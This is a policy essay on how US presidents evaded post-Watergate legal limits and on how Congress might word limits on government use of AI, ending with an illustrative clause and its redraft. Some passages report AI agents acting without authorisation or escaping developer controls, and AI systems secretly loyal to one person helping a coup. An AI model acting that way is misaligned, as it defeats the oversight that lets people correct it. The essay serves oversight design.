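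Schiff, by then a senator, reintroduced the Protecting Our Democracy Act in September 2025, when Trump was president again and Republicans controlled both chambers. Waldman welcomed the bill but warned that Trump's opponents might be tempted to leave presidential powers intact in the hope of using them later.

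## How the limits were avoided, and whether they worked

If Schiff's bill became law, presidents could try to get around it as they have gotten around similar laws for fifty years. They have used six main methods, often two or three at a time.

### Six ways round a limit

One way presidents have avoided the limits is to accept the law but read a key word in it so narrowly that it does not cover what they are doing, as Obama did with "hostilities" over Libya. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, observes that presidents of both parties have looked for ways to keep using force past 60 days without a vote. A president can also read a grant of power too broadly, as Trump did when he claimed that a power to "regulate" imports let him tax them.

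When the executive branch keeps its interpretation of a law secret, nobody outside the branch can argue with it. Yoo's opinions on wiretapping stayed secret for years, as did the government's view that everyone's telephone records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. Even published opinions on the use of force are seldom challenged. Bridgeman and Pomper write in *Policy Roundtable* that many of the rules in this area come from past practice and the executive's own legal opinions, which another branch rarely, if ever, checks.

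Presidents also weaken oversight by dismissing officials, leaving posts empty or withholding money. Besides the inspectors general, Wehle and Garrity cite the Federal Election Commission, which could not enforce campaign finance law in Trump's first term because he appointed too few members. Congress gave FBI directors a ten-year term in 1976, but Trump has forced out two of them, according to Bendavid's *Trump attacks Watergate laws in massive shift of ethics system*.

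Sometimes a court strikes down the enforcement clause, and the president escapes the limit without doing anything. According to the Miller Center's *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies*, Congress included legislative vetoes in the emergency laws so that presidents would continue to face resistance when they used the powers. The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* invalidated the vetoes but left the emergency powers in place.

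After a crisis, Congress or an attorney general may lawfully loosen a limit, as Ashcroft did for the FBI in 2002. This hardly counts as evasion when the change is public, since a later Congress may reasonably decide that an earlier one was too strict. A president who openly disregards a limit, however, acts against the text of the law and offers little or no legal defence at the time. The clearest example is Trump's two-sentence emails firing inspectors general in January 2025.

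| Law | Route of avoidance | Who could object | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution: 60-day limit | Narrow reading of "hostilities" | Congress, by a law that the president can veto | The Libya campaign of 2011 ran past the limit |
| War Powers Resolution and National Emergencies Act: concurrent resolutions | Loss of the enforcement clause in court | Two-thirds of each chamber | Trump's vetoes of 2019 and 2020 stood, and he ignored the resolution of June 2026 |
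| FISA, 2001–07 | Secret legal opinion, then lawful loosening | Government lawyers; targets, who could not prove that they were targets | The lawyers forced some changes, and Congress later legalised most of the disputed wiretapping |
| FISA: business records (Section 215) | Secret reading of "relevant" | A telephone customer, once a leak supplied proof | An appeals court rejected the reading, and Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 |
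| Levi's guidelines for the FBI | Lawful loosening | Nobody outside the executive branch | Attorneys general relaxed the rules in 1983, 2002 and 2008 |
| Duty to report covert action | Generous reading of "timely" | The intelligence committees, once they knew | The press exposed the Iran arms sales, and Congress tightened the rules in 1991 |
| Inspector General Act | Removal of the overseer, in open disregard of the notice rule | The dismissed inspectors | A judge found a violation but reinstated nobody |
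| Impoundment Control Act | Narrow reading of the duty to release money, with a late request | The comptroller general; grant recipients, if the courts let them | About $4 billion lapsed in 2025, and Trump used the method again in 2026 |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Broad reading of "regulate" | Importers | The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs |
| Independent counsel law | Lawful loosening, by expiry | Members of Congress who wanted to renew it | The law lapsed in 1999 |

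Most of these ways of avoiding the limits work only if Congress and the courts allow them. In *The 21st Century National Security Constitution* (2023), Koh recalls that his 1990 book on the subject described recurrent patterns of "executive activism, congressional passivity, and judicial tolerance". Between the two books, Koh himself defended the narrow reading of "hostilities" as Obama's State Department lawyer, so knowing about the pattern does not seem to protect much against it.

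### What the limits that held had in common

The tariff case is the clearest defeat for a president in the table. The importers could show a judge what they had been charged, Congress had set up a court to hear such disputes, and a refund would repair the harm. Other challengers had only some of these advantages. Targets of the warrantless wiretaps had a right to sue but no usable proof. The dismissed inspectors general had proof, but the judge thought reinstating them would achieve little. The foreign aid organisations faced large losses, but the Supreme Court thought they probably had no right to sue. An outside party with standing can therefore help enforce a limit only if the law also lets that party sue and a court can undo the violation.

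Suits over war have done worse than any of these. Nzelibe (2006) cites one more failure, *Doe v. Bush*, in which a federal appeals court in 2003 dismissed a suit to stop the invasion of Iraq.

Relying on judges is also risky. The Supreme Court ruled for the importers, but it also struck down the legislative veto and, in *Slaughter*, a limit on dismissals. Waldman argues that courts played little part in most periods of reform and that federal judges have been most active, especially in this century, in undoing earlier reforms.

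A limit is harder to evade if the government needs a court order before it acts. An inspector general usually finds out about a bad contract after the department has signed it, but the FBI has to persuade a FISA judge before it taps a suspect's telephone. That rule still governs individual wiretaps inside the country, but it failed in 2001 because the NSA did not apply for court orders. The telephone companies could have insisted on a court order or the attorney general's certificate, but they helped even though at least one letter to them lacked his approval. Congress later gave them immunity. Such a rule depends on the government needing help from someone who will refuse without the right document.

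Congress can also require an action to stop unless Congress votes to continue it. This should make a large difference, because members find it easier to block a resolution against a war than to vote for the war. By late March 2026 the Senate had refused three times, by 53 votes to 47, to end the war with Iran, but Goldsmith and Bauer, in *It's the President's War*, doubted that all 53 senators would vote to authorise it. Under the War Powers Resolution, Trump needed that authorisation by 1 May. He continued the war without it, which he could do because withdrawal depends on the president's order.

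Funding limits differ from other limits because officials cannot lawfully spend money Congress has not provided. The threat of a funding cut-off got Nixon to stop bombing Cambodia in 1973. But Reagan's staff got around a funding limit by finding foreign donors for the Contras, and a transition rule kept surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act going after the law lapsed.

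Disclosure has a stronger record of exposing abuses than disclosure through legally protected channels does. Most of the large abuses came to light through the press or a leak: Hersh's report in 1974, the Lebanese magazine in 1986, the New York Times in 2005 and Snowden in 2013. Official inquiries then supplied most of the detail. Glenn Fine's audit of the FBI, however, uncovered violations that agents had not reported. Michael Atkinson used a lawful channel to tell Congress about the whistleblower complaint against Trump, and Trump dismissed him the next year.

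Fewer than a dozen laws are too few to show that any of these features caused a limit to last. The features also overlap, so nobody can tell from the tariff case whether the importers' losses or their special court mattered more. Private parties have had the most success enforcing laws about money, which judges have long been more willing to rule on than war. Congress may also have written its firmest rules where presidents resisted least, and many of the hardest tests come from one president, Trump. The cases do support the narrower claim that a limit usually failed when a determined president wanted to act and nobody outside his control could win an effective court order, withhold cooperation or cut off the money.

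### Whether politics does the real work

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2011) that politics constrains presidents but law barely does. If they are right, this list of features matters little. As Huq (2012) summarizes their reasoning in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, Congress and the courts know less than the executive and move more slowly, so in a crisis Congress hands it power and judges defer to it. They also argue that statutes contain so many exceptions and flexible standards that government lawyers can usually justify what the president wants.

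Posner and Vermeule argue that a president holds back because he needs to stay popular and credible. Voters cannot see his motives directly, so a well-meaning president tries to prove them by doing things that a badly motivated one would be unwilling to do, such as sharing power with opponents or publishing information. Posner and Vermeule think these pressures make tyranny unlikely. According to a review in The American Conservative, they write that statutes like the War Powers Resolution "have a Potemkin quality".

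Posner and Vermeule later listed a dozen episodes as support for their argument in *The Executive Unbound, revisited*, including the Libya campaign and Obama's immigration policies, which closely resembled a bill that Congress had refused to pass. Trump's second term has added others. Two days after the war with Iran began, Super wrote in *A Different Approach to War Powers Regulation* (2026) that the attacks on Venezuela and Iran "sound the death knell" for Congress's right to declare war.

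But the Iran war also counts against the other half of the theory, that public opinion is the real restraint on presidents. Goldsmith and Bauer cite a Pew poll from March 2026 in which 61 per cent of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling the war and 37 per cent approved. He still continued it past the 60-day limit, with congressional elections due that November. Posner and Vermeule argue that presidents who cannot run again still care about their legacy, but that is a much weaker pressure than an election.

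The tariff case also fits poorly with Posner and Vermeule's argument. Trump wanted the tariffs and his party controlled Congress, yet he lost in court over the wording of a statute. They acknowledge a handful of great cases in which judges checked a president, but treat these as exceptions. They also note that court orders accounted for less than 4 per cent of releases from the Guantánamo Bay prison. That figure would not count any prisoner whom the government released because it expected to lose in court.

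*A review of The Executive Unbound*, in the Claremont Review of Books, objects that rivalry between the branches still works, even between members of the same party. Its example is that Democrats in Congress were reluctant to give Obama more power to cancel spending. Four Republican senators similarly voted against the Iran war in June 2026, but the Senate's majority against the war did not last.

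Huq argues that law and politics work together. On 25 September 2008, with the financial system close to collapse, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson got down on one knee before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and begged for Congress to act. He and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had just told congressional leaders that the Fed had reached the limits of its legal authority. Paulson had far more expertise than Congress and an emergency to point to, so on Posner and Vermeule's account he had little reason to beg Congress for help.

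The March 2004 confrontation over the NSA's wiretapping fits Huq's account well. The public did not know about the programme, so public opinion could not restrain Bush directly. Justice Department lawyers threatened to resign because they thought part of the programme was unlawful. Bush probably gave way because their resignations, in an election year, would have damaged him politically by alerting the public that something was badly wrong.

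### Whether lawyers, courts and watchdogs do

Goldsmith, one of those lawyers, drew a more hopeful conclusion in *Power and Constraint* (2012). As Huq quotes him, Bush's counterterrorism policies survived to the extent that the other branches had "vetted, altered, blessed" them and attached restrictions. Goldsmith thinks the courts, Congress, government lawyers, inspectors general and the press form a system of checks that still works. Mortenson's review of the two books, *Law Matters, Even to the Executive* (2014), sided with Goldsmith. Mortenson thinks legal rules often make officials act against their own policy preferences, because American political culture respects legality. He warns that scholars who keep telling people that law is irrelevant could help make it so.

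If Mortenson is right about the mechanism, the system needs officials who share that respect. David Dorsen, a lawyer on the Senate Watergate Committee's staff, told Bendavid that Nixon accepted that the laws applied to him, whereas "Trump considers himself above the law". The White House replied that Trump was restoring the integrity of the executive branch. Whatever his motives, several of the checks on Goldsmith's list, especially the inspectors general, have weakened since January 2025.

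In March 2026 Goldsmith told Bauer that he did not think the 60-day limit would trouble the administration legally, though the date might still focus debate in Congress. Bauer recalled that in 2011 Obama's White House worked hard to show that its position on Libya was lawful, and he did not expect Trump's to make the same effort. But the administration eventually gave three different explanations for missing the deadline, so it apparently still thought saying nothing would do it some harm.

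In his 2022 interview with Harvard Law Today, Goldsmith said that checks on a president ultimately depend on whom Americans elect and how hard they press Congress and officials to resist abuse. He also credited unwritten norms with stopping agencies from carrying out some of Trump's wishes in his first term. This puts him closer to Posner and Vermeule than their books suggest. They still disagree about whether a law changes how much pressure people can apply. The evidence from 2004 and the tariff case suggests that it does.

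### Whether the reforms took too much

John Yoo and other defenders of presidential power object instead that the laws took away powers the Constitution gives presidents. "Several of the Watergate reforms went too far," Yoo told Bendavid in 2025, adding that the presidency and the separation of powers had "functioned better" before. An essay for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network, calls the War Powers Resolution unnecessary as well as unconstitutional.

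The Supreme Court has agreed with this side on the legislative veto and on dismissals. It disagreed in 1988, when it upheld the independent counsel law, and again in 2026 over tariffs. The constitutional claim therefore has to be judged separately for each limit. It is most plausible for rules on whom a president may dismiss, and much less plausible for limits on spending and domestic wiretaps, where the Constitution gives Congress powers of its own.

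*The Underappreciated Legacy of the War Powers Resolution* (Anderson, 2023) dates the broadest version of the claim about war to 1950, when Secretary of State Dean Acheson defended President Truman's entry into the Korean War with a memorandum that never mentioned Congress's power to declare war. *War Powers Reform* notes that the administration relied on nearly a hundred earlier uses of force without Congress's express approval, all of them much smaller. Anderson adds that, up to 2023, the executive had objected on constitutional grounds to parts of the War Powers Resolution but never to the whole law.

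Yoo remarked that the presidency worked better before the reforms. Both parties came to regret the independent counsel law, which gives his view some support. But the Church Committee found political spying under every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Nixon, which is strong evidence against it.

### Wars that did not happen

Anderson thinks critics have judged the War Powers Resolution too harshly, and he finds "an impressive record of compliance" outside the disputed cases. In the half century after 1973, the United States did not enter any major armed conflict without a statute authorising it. The invasions of Grenada and Panama ended within the resolution's time limit, and no president openly kept ground troops in sustained combat beyond it.

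Political scientists have tried to test such claims with data. *Ballotbox Diplomacy* (Auerswald and Cowhey 1997) examines the War Powers Resolution, while *War and Responsibility* (Hulme 2025) asks more broadly whether Congress restrains presidents. Hulme argues that a president who fights a costly war alone takes all the blame if it goes badly, so he will risk one only if Congress has voted for it and has to share the responsibility. The theory also holds that members of Congress want to avoid blame, so they leave small operations to the president even when they support them.

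To test this, Hulme studied nearly 200 international crises since the Second World War. He had speeches by leading members of Congress on foreign policy coded by hand for whether they supported or opposed using force. Where the United States used force, he counted only speeches made beforehand. He combined the results into a score for each crisis and compared it with how much force the president used. A second version, in which a language model labelled speeches from all members, gave very similar results.

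Presidents almost never began significant combat against the wishes of Congress, as measured by those speeches. The exceptions were isolated strikes and deployments with little risk to Americans. After Korea, no president started a full-scale war, which Hulme defines as one with more than 1,000 American combat deaths, without formal authorisation. The deadliest unauthorised operations he identifies, in Panama and Somalia, led to fewer than 25 American combat deaths. Before the Panama invasion, the Senate declared by 99 votes to 1 that the president had authority to act there, but set aside a proposal to authorise force. Representative Jack Kingston described the same attitude towards Islamic State in 2014, when he said many colleagues would prefer to say, "Just bomb the place and tell us about it later".

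Hulme's study is good evidence that a vote in Congress matters to presidents, but it weakens the case for the War Powers Resolution. The pattern he finds begins after 1953, twenty years before Congress passed the law. The absence of big unauthorised wars since 1973, on which Anderson relies, might therefore have continued without the law.

The war with Iran tests both Anderson's and Hulme's findings. It is a large exception to Anderson's record of compliance, although the fighting after the deadline was at sea and from the air, not the long ground war he chiefly had in mind. Hulme's definition of a full-scale war, which relies mainly on American deaths, excludes it because only 13 American service members had died by early May. Bauer objects to that measure, saying the war caused the largest disruption of oil supplies in history and cost billions of dollars in equipment. Hulme's scores also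 cover only the period before fighting begins, so they don't measure what happens when Congress turns against a war already under way. Both chambers turned against this war in June 2026, but Trump continued it.

The deeper difficulty is that an action a president gives up because of a law usually leaves no record. If an FBI agent decides against a wiretap because the evidence would not satisfy a judge, there is no application to count. Hulme lists crises in which a president apparently wanted to use force but held back because Congress had not authorised it. He has to infer motives from documents and recollections, and a president who changed his mind for other reasons may blame Congress. Obama's decision not to strike Syria in 2013 is hard to classify for this reason.

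Secret violations can also leave no public record. SHAMROCK, the collection of telegrams, ran for almost thirty years before the public learned of it. Counting known violations therefore misses both officials who obeyed the law and those who broke it without getting caught, and nobody knows which group is larger.

Comparisons over time give a little evidence about whether the limits worked. According to Wehle and Garrity, Nixon's administration impounded between 17 and 20 per cent of the money Congress provided in each year from 1971 to 1974. After the Impoundment Control Act, Carter used a pocket rescission in 1977, and no president used another for 48 years. The act may have deterred them, or they may have followed custom or seen no need. The act's wording on late requests did not stop Trump in 2025, so whatever restrained his predecessors was probably more than the text.

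## Whether AI legislation has a comparable political opportunity

A new limit on the use of AI needs either the president's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. In the elections of 3 November 2026, the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. The New Republic's *Trump Has a Secret Plan to Evade Accountability. Will Dems Defeat It?* calls the result the biggest midterm landslide since the Watergate era, so the 1974 midterms are the obvious comparison.

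### Seats and votes

By 4 December the Democrats had won 260 House seats, with two races undecided (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). They will hold the Senate by 56 to 44 after flipping nine Republican seats. They last gained that many in a midterm in 1958, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*.

The table shows how many Republican votes a veto override requires if every Democrat supports it and every member votes.

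| | Congress of 1973–74 | Congress elected in 1974 | Congress elected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats in the House | 242 | 291 | At least 260 |
| Republican votes needed there | 48 | None | 30 at most |
| Democrats in the Senate | 56 | 60, later 61 | 56 |
| Republican votes needed there | 11 | 7, later 6 | 11 |

The Congress that overrode Nixon's veto of the War Powers Resolution had the same number of Democratic senators as the new one will have, and fewer Democrats in the House, so the seat count doesn't rule out an override in 2027. But even if every Democrat voted to override, at least 11 of the 44 Republican senators would have to join them, and only four Republican senators voted for the June resolution against the Iran war, even though the war was unpopular.

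Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so the Democrats need only four Republicans to pass a bill that Trump is willing to sign. His attitude to AI rules therefore matters more than the size of the Democratic majority.

Public opinion gives Republicans some reason to cooperate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that 66 per cent of registered voters in an October survey wanted more regulation of AI. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* cites an NBC News exit poll in which 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the exit poll combined AI with data centres, which many voters associate with higher electricity bills, so it is weak evidence of whether voters want to restrict the government's use of AI. In 1974, by contrast, voters in both parties distrusted the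 government itself.

### What Trump might sign

In September 2026 Trump dismissed calls for AI guardrails, saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. He also told Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, that month that fears of AI taking over were a "hoax" (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*). The White House accord on AI that followed in late September was voluntary, so companies have no legal obligation to follow it.

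Opponents of an AI law can still argue that the accord has already dealt with the problem, much as Ford's administration could point to its own rules when reformers wanted a charter for the intelligence agencies.

Trump sounded more flexible around the election. The day before it, a podcast released an interview in which he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if the Democrats won, but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals" (NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026)). Less than a week later he told CBS's 60 Minutes, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. He did not say how strict a rule he would accept (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, told McQue (2026) that he thinks Trump is persuadable because "he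 changes his mind every day" (*Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

These remarks are more encouraging for rules on companies than for limits on presidents. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that, in the same CBS interview, Trump said the Justice Department could manage the risks of AI and claimed to have told the head of one large AI company to prepare for prison. Guardrails that depend on a president's own prosecutors would give him more influence over AI companies. Someone worried about an AI-enabled power grab might reasonably consider that worse than having no guardrails.

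Carter could sign limits that responded to other presidents' conduct, but Trump would have to accept limits that Democrats present as a response to his own. A law that took effect in January 2029 might avoid this difficulty, because neither party knows who will be president then. The Electoral Count Reform Act passed under similar uncertainty. But a delayed law would not limit the president's conduct for the next two years.

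### Plans for the presidency and plans for AI

House Democrats are writing bills to limit a president's emergency powers, and lawyers are working on ways to protect the Justice Department from White House pressure, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Making Plans to Clean Up Government* (2026). Other proposals would require blind trusts for wealthy officials and make it harder to dismiss career civil servants (Cronin, *Democrats Make Plans to Roll Back Presidential Power*, 2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia wants more disclosure about pardons and a ban on large donations by the people who receive them. Some Democrats compare the moment to Watergate, although little is likely to become law while Trump can veto it, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's summary of an article in The Hill (*Democrații vor să limiteze puterile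 viitorilor președinți ai SUA*).

Conservatives reply that Democrats will not restrict their own presidents. Carter's record is evidence against that claim, but President Biden's White House quietly resisted several parts of the Protecting Our Democracy Act.

Democrats' AI plans are mostly separate from their plans to limit presidential power. The AI plans cover independent testing of advanced models, companies' liability for harm and the cost of data centres, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Claims Journal. Some Democrats want to go further. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause in advanced AI development. Disagreements among Democrats will probably slow legislation, and attention will probably turn quickly to the 2028 presidential race, according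 to National Law Review.

Neither set of plans directly addresses an AI-enabled power grab. The proposals on the presidency concern older tools such as pardons and emergency declarations, while the AI proposals mainly concern what companies sell. Limits on emergency powers could still help, since a president might declare an emergency to justify deploying troops, whatever technology the troops used.

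Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October, Democratic committee leaders in the House asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX about their security practices and asked them to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.

Congress will probably learn more from AI companies than from federal agencies. The New Republic expects Trump to order his administration to ignore subpoenas, and doubts that the Justice Department would prosecute anyone who obeyed him. The White House has already claimed that the planned investigations of the administration may amount to "blatant criminality", according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). The companies cannot claim executive privilege and have reasons not to antagonise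 a majority that is considering new taxes and liability rules for them. Those that sell to the government may also know how agencies use their products.

Democrats disagree about how much effort to put into accountability. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker, said the morning after the election that voters had chosen the party to make life more affordable and did not want it to "get even". Representative Tom Suozzi of New York proposed that House Democrats spend three-quarters of their time on living costs and a quarter on accountability.

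### Whether a matching scandal exists

Most of the AI incidents of 2026 involved AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) doing things nobody had authorised. The incidents have given Congress a reason to question companies and strengthened the case for laws on containment and testing. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

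People respond to a scandal by trying to prevent the particular wrong it exposed. After the Watergate burglary and the firing of Archibald Cox, Congress wrote rules for special prosecutors. The Church Committee's findings on political spying led to FISA. If an AI agent escapes its developer's controls, Congress is likely to ask how to test and confine such agents. It has less reason to ask what happens when an agent works exactly as intended for an official who is breaking the law. A testing law could help with both problems, but only if it gave outsiders regular access to the most capable systems and legislators wrote it with the second problem in mind.

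The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is closer to the abuses of the 1970s. In 2026 they clashed over the use of Anthropic's AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both uses could aid a power grab, because surveillance can identify a government's opponents and autonomous weapons reduce the need for soldiers, who might refuse an order. The dispute also made the public aware of a question that the two sides would otherwise have settled privately by contract.

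The dispute still falls short of what Congress had in 1975. The two sides disagreed about what the military should be free to do, whereas the Church Committee documented what agencies had already done to named people. A member of Congress who trusts the Pentagon can see the dispute as an ordinary argument with a supplier, but no member could see the FBI's letter to Martin Luther King that way.

### Whether exposure would come in time

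*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives supporters of AI legislation a reason not to wait for a suitable scandal. It argues that a coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, and that AI systems could replace those people.

Those people have also been the main ones to expose abuses. Major Hal Knight could expose the secret bombing of Cambodia, and John Dean the Watergate cover-up, because each had taken part. Others have limited abuses by threatening to resign, as Justice Department lawyers did in 2004. If software had guided the bombers and filed the false reports, there might have been no participant to expose the bombing. An unlawful operation that needed only a few loyal people could stay secret until it had succeeded, and by then Congress might be unable to respond.

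One reply is that misuse would probably begin on a small scale, while agencies still depended on many people. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports this, since the military could not decide in secret how to use a product that someone else controlled. Computer systems also leave records. Reviews of the FBI's searches of Section 702 data found hundreds of thousands of improper searches without any agent having to confess.

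The history of the 1970s weakens this reply. SHAMROCK, the collection of international telegrams, depended on three private companies but stayed secret for almost thirty years. Records help only if someone outside the operation can read them, and the reviews of FBI searches existed because Congress and the FISA court had already required oversight. Early misuse may well be visible in principle, but the people with the power to stop it may not see it.

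Another reply, which the record supports more strongly, is that Congress can draft laws before a scandal and pass them afterwards. Senator Thomas Eagleton had promoted war powers legislation since 1971, and Congress overrode Nixon's veto less than four months after Knight testified. Surveillance law took much longer, partly because supporters had to work out the details with two administrations. Carter signed FISA almost four years after Seymour Hersh's report on the CIA.

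But preparation shortens only the time between exposure and legislation. The bombing of Cambodia had gone on for four years before Knight testified, and a draft bill could not have made him testify sooner. If Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are right, the danger lies in the period of secrecy. Their argument is strongest for a future in which AI has replaced most of the people involved, and weaker for 2027, when leakers and reluctant officials will probably still matter. The present is therefore a better time to legislate than a later crisis might be.

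### The defence bill and the states

Congress can add a provision to a must-pass bill without a national scandal, as it did when it tightened the rules on dismissing inspectors general through the defence bill of 2022. In 2026 the obvious candidate is the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urges Congress to use that bill to make sure the Pentagon meets its legal and ethical obligations as it develops military AI. Such a provision would directly address the government's use of AI, which most of the Democrats' AI plans do not.

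The bill's prospects were uncertain in mid-November. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Congress still had to negotiate a final text, and that Republicans wanted to secure their priorities before losing control. If Republicans run out of time, Democrats will lead the negotiations in January. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, which may make members of both parties more willing to set conditions.

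Trump needs the defence bill, but he will accept only so many conditions to get it. A rule on military AI would compete with the Democrats' demands over Iran and the dispute over Section 702 surveillance. Party leaders may drop the AI rule to get something that voters care about more.

State legislatures can act without Congress or the president. California and Colorado, for example, have laws on automated decision-making that take effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review expects state laws to keep setting the standard that companies must meet, because Democrats in Congress generally want federal rules to add to state protections, not replace them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but his order cannot repeal them.

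State laws can require companies to keep records, report incidents or protect employees who speak out, and a company that operates nationally may find it simplest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. But a state generally cannot tell the president, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies how to use AI, so its laws offer more protection against a company leader who tries to seize power than against a president who does.

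## What the record suggests for the wording of an AI law

Lawyers in the executive branch would be the first to interpret any limit on AI that Congress passed, so its wording would matter from the first day. Researchers and senators have already published rules detailed enough to compare with the laws of the 1970s.

### What the proposals would forbid or require

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) recommends that developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. It also recommends that governments make sure no one person controls enough military AI to stage one.

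A developer might train an AI system to secretly serve one person, and the system could still behave well in every test. The report therefore proposes audits for hidden loyalties, in which outside experts examine the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that trained it. It also proposes that armed forces buy from several independent developers, so that one compromised supplier could not control everything. Under its proposals, developers would share political strategy tools widely, and several government bodies would oversee military tools.

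In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, an essay on the Institute for Law & AI's website, the law professor Rozenshtein (2025) worries more about presidential control that looks lawful. A president cannot supervise nearly three million federal employees, but he could put an AI system trained on his preferences into every agency's daily work. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress authorise highly capable systems before agencies deploy them, end emergency declarations after 30 or 60 days unless they are renewed, and create an inspector general for AI. He acknowledges that presidents can veto such laws, read them narrowly or classify the systems, and that an agency may come to dominate its inspector.

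The bills in Congress are narrower, applying only to the Defense Department. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York followed in June with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. MeriTalk describes a third bill, Adam Schiff's HALO Act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee also put AI rules in its defence bill, most of them from a Democratic text that the committee's Republican majority accepted.

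| Proposal | Rule on people in the United States | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's bill | No AI monitoring or profiling without an "individualized, articulable legal basis" | Notice to Congress within five days if the defence secretary waives the rule on autonomous weapons |
| Gillibrand's bill | No AI tracking, scoring or watchlists of Americans, with exceptions | Written approval by a senior official; notice to Congress, normally 15 days before first use |
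| Schiff's bill | No AI profiling based solely on constitutionally protected activity, even when the Pentagon is helping another agency | New review after significant changes; confidential channels for whistleblowers |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Less specific protection against surveillance than in the other bills | Records of how weapons selected targets; a database of failures |

Neither Slotkin's bill nor Gillibrand's names an outside auditor or gives an injured person a right to sue. Gillibrand's also shows why the placement of an exception matters. It lists six purposes for which the Pentagon may not use AI to analyse Americans, such as tracking their movements. The sixth ends with an exception for activity that federal law expressly authorises and that has a documented legal basis, and a government lawyer could argue that this exception covers all six.

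### A short clause and how it would fail

The following clause is an illustration and comes from no actual bill.

> *Illustration, first draft*
>
> (a) No federal agency may use artificial intelligence for unlawful domestic coercion.
>
> (b) An agency that deploys an AI system capable of domestic coercion shall report it to Congress within 48 hours of deployment.
>
> (c) The agency's inspector general shall audit compliance with this section.

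Suppose a president faces large protests a month before an election. The Department of Homeland Security leases an AI system that combines phone locations, social media posts and licence plate records. The system ranks the protests' organisers by influence, looks for minor offences they have committed, and sends agents a daily list of people to detain.

The department could call the first months a pilot and argue that it had not deployed anything, so the 48-hour deadline would never start to run. Gillibrand's bill partly closes this gap because it exempts tests only in "a controlled environment", and a test on real protesters in a city would not qualify. But the bill requires notice only before the first deployment of each category of system. Under a similar rule, an agency could report a modest tool and later add a much more powerful one of the same category without telling Congress.

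The word "unlawful" is a larger weakness, because the clause forbids only what other laws already forbid and lets the executive decide what that is. The Office of Legal Counsel could advise in secret that agents may detain anyone who has committed an offence, and that the software only sets the order of detention. Choosing people for their politics would still violate the First Amendment, but someone would have to prove that they were chosen for that reason. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of AI agents at the tax authority that pick political opponents for audits without leaving any record of a conscious decision.

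If the inspector general asked for the system's records, the president could dismiss him by email. Protesters who had not yet been detained would not know they were on the list, and those in custody would know only the charge. They could contest the arrest, but the clause gives them no right to challenge the system that selected them.

If a bomb exploded at a rally, Congress might within days use a spending bill to add an exception, with no end date, for "preventing political violence". That would legalise what the department had been doing in secret.

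Finally, the president could say that Congress has no authority over how he runs the executive branch and order the department to report nothing. The clause has no penalty, so the department could keep paying the supplier and using the lists. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the Trump administration has already responded to parts of the previous year's defence law by denying Congress's authority or refusing to comply.

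### The clause redrafted

> *Illustration, second draft*
>
> 1. "Domestic coercion" means surveillance, search, arrest, detention or force against people in the United States. An agency "uses" AI for it whenever an AI system selects or ranks real people for coercion or carries out the coercion, even in a test and even if an official makes the final decision.
> 2. No agency may use AI for domestic coercion without an approval under section 3. No approval may let an agency select people because of their speech, protests, votes or party.
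> 3. A special court may approve a named system for a stated purpose for up to one year. A significant change to the system requires a new approval. If lives are in immediate danger, an agency may begin at once, but it must apply within 48 hours and stop if the court refuses.
> 4. No official may rely on a legal opinion about this Act unless the attorney general has published its reasoning.
> 5. The agency's inspector general, the Government Accountability Office and a court-appointed expert must each have direct access to the system and its records. The supplier must keep a copy of the records outside the agency's control.
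> 6. The agency must tell people within 90 days that AI selected them, unless the court allows a delay. They may sue the United States for damages and for an order to stop the use.
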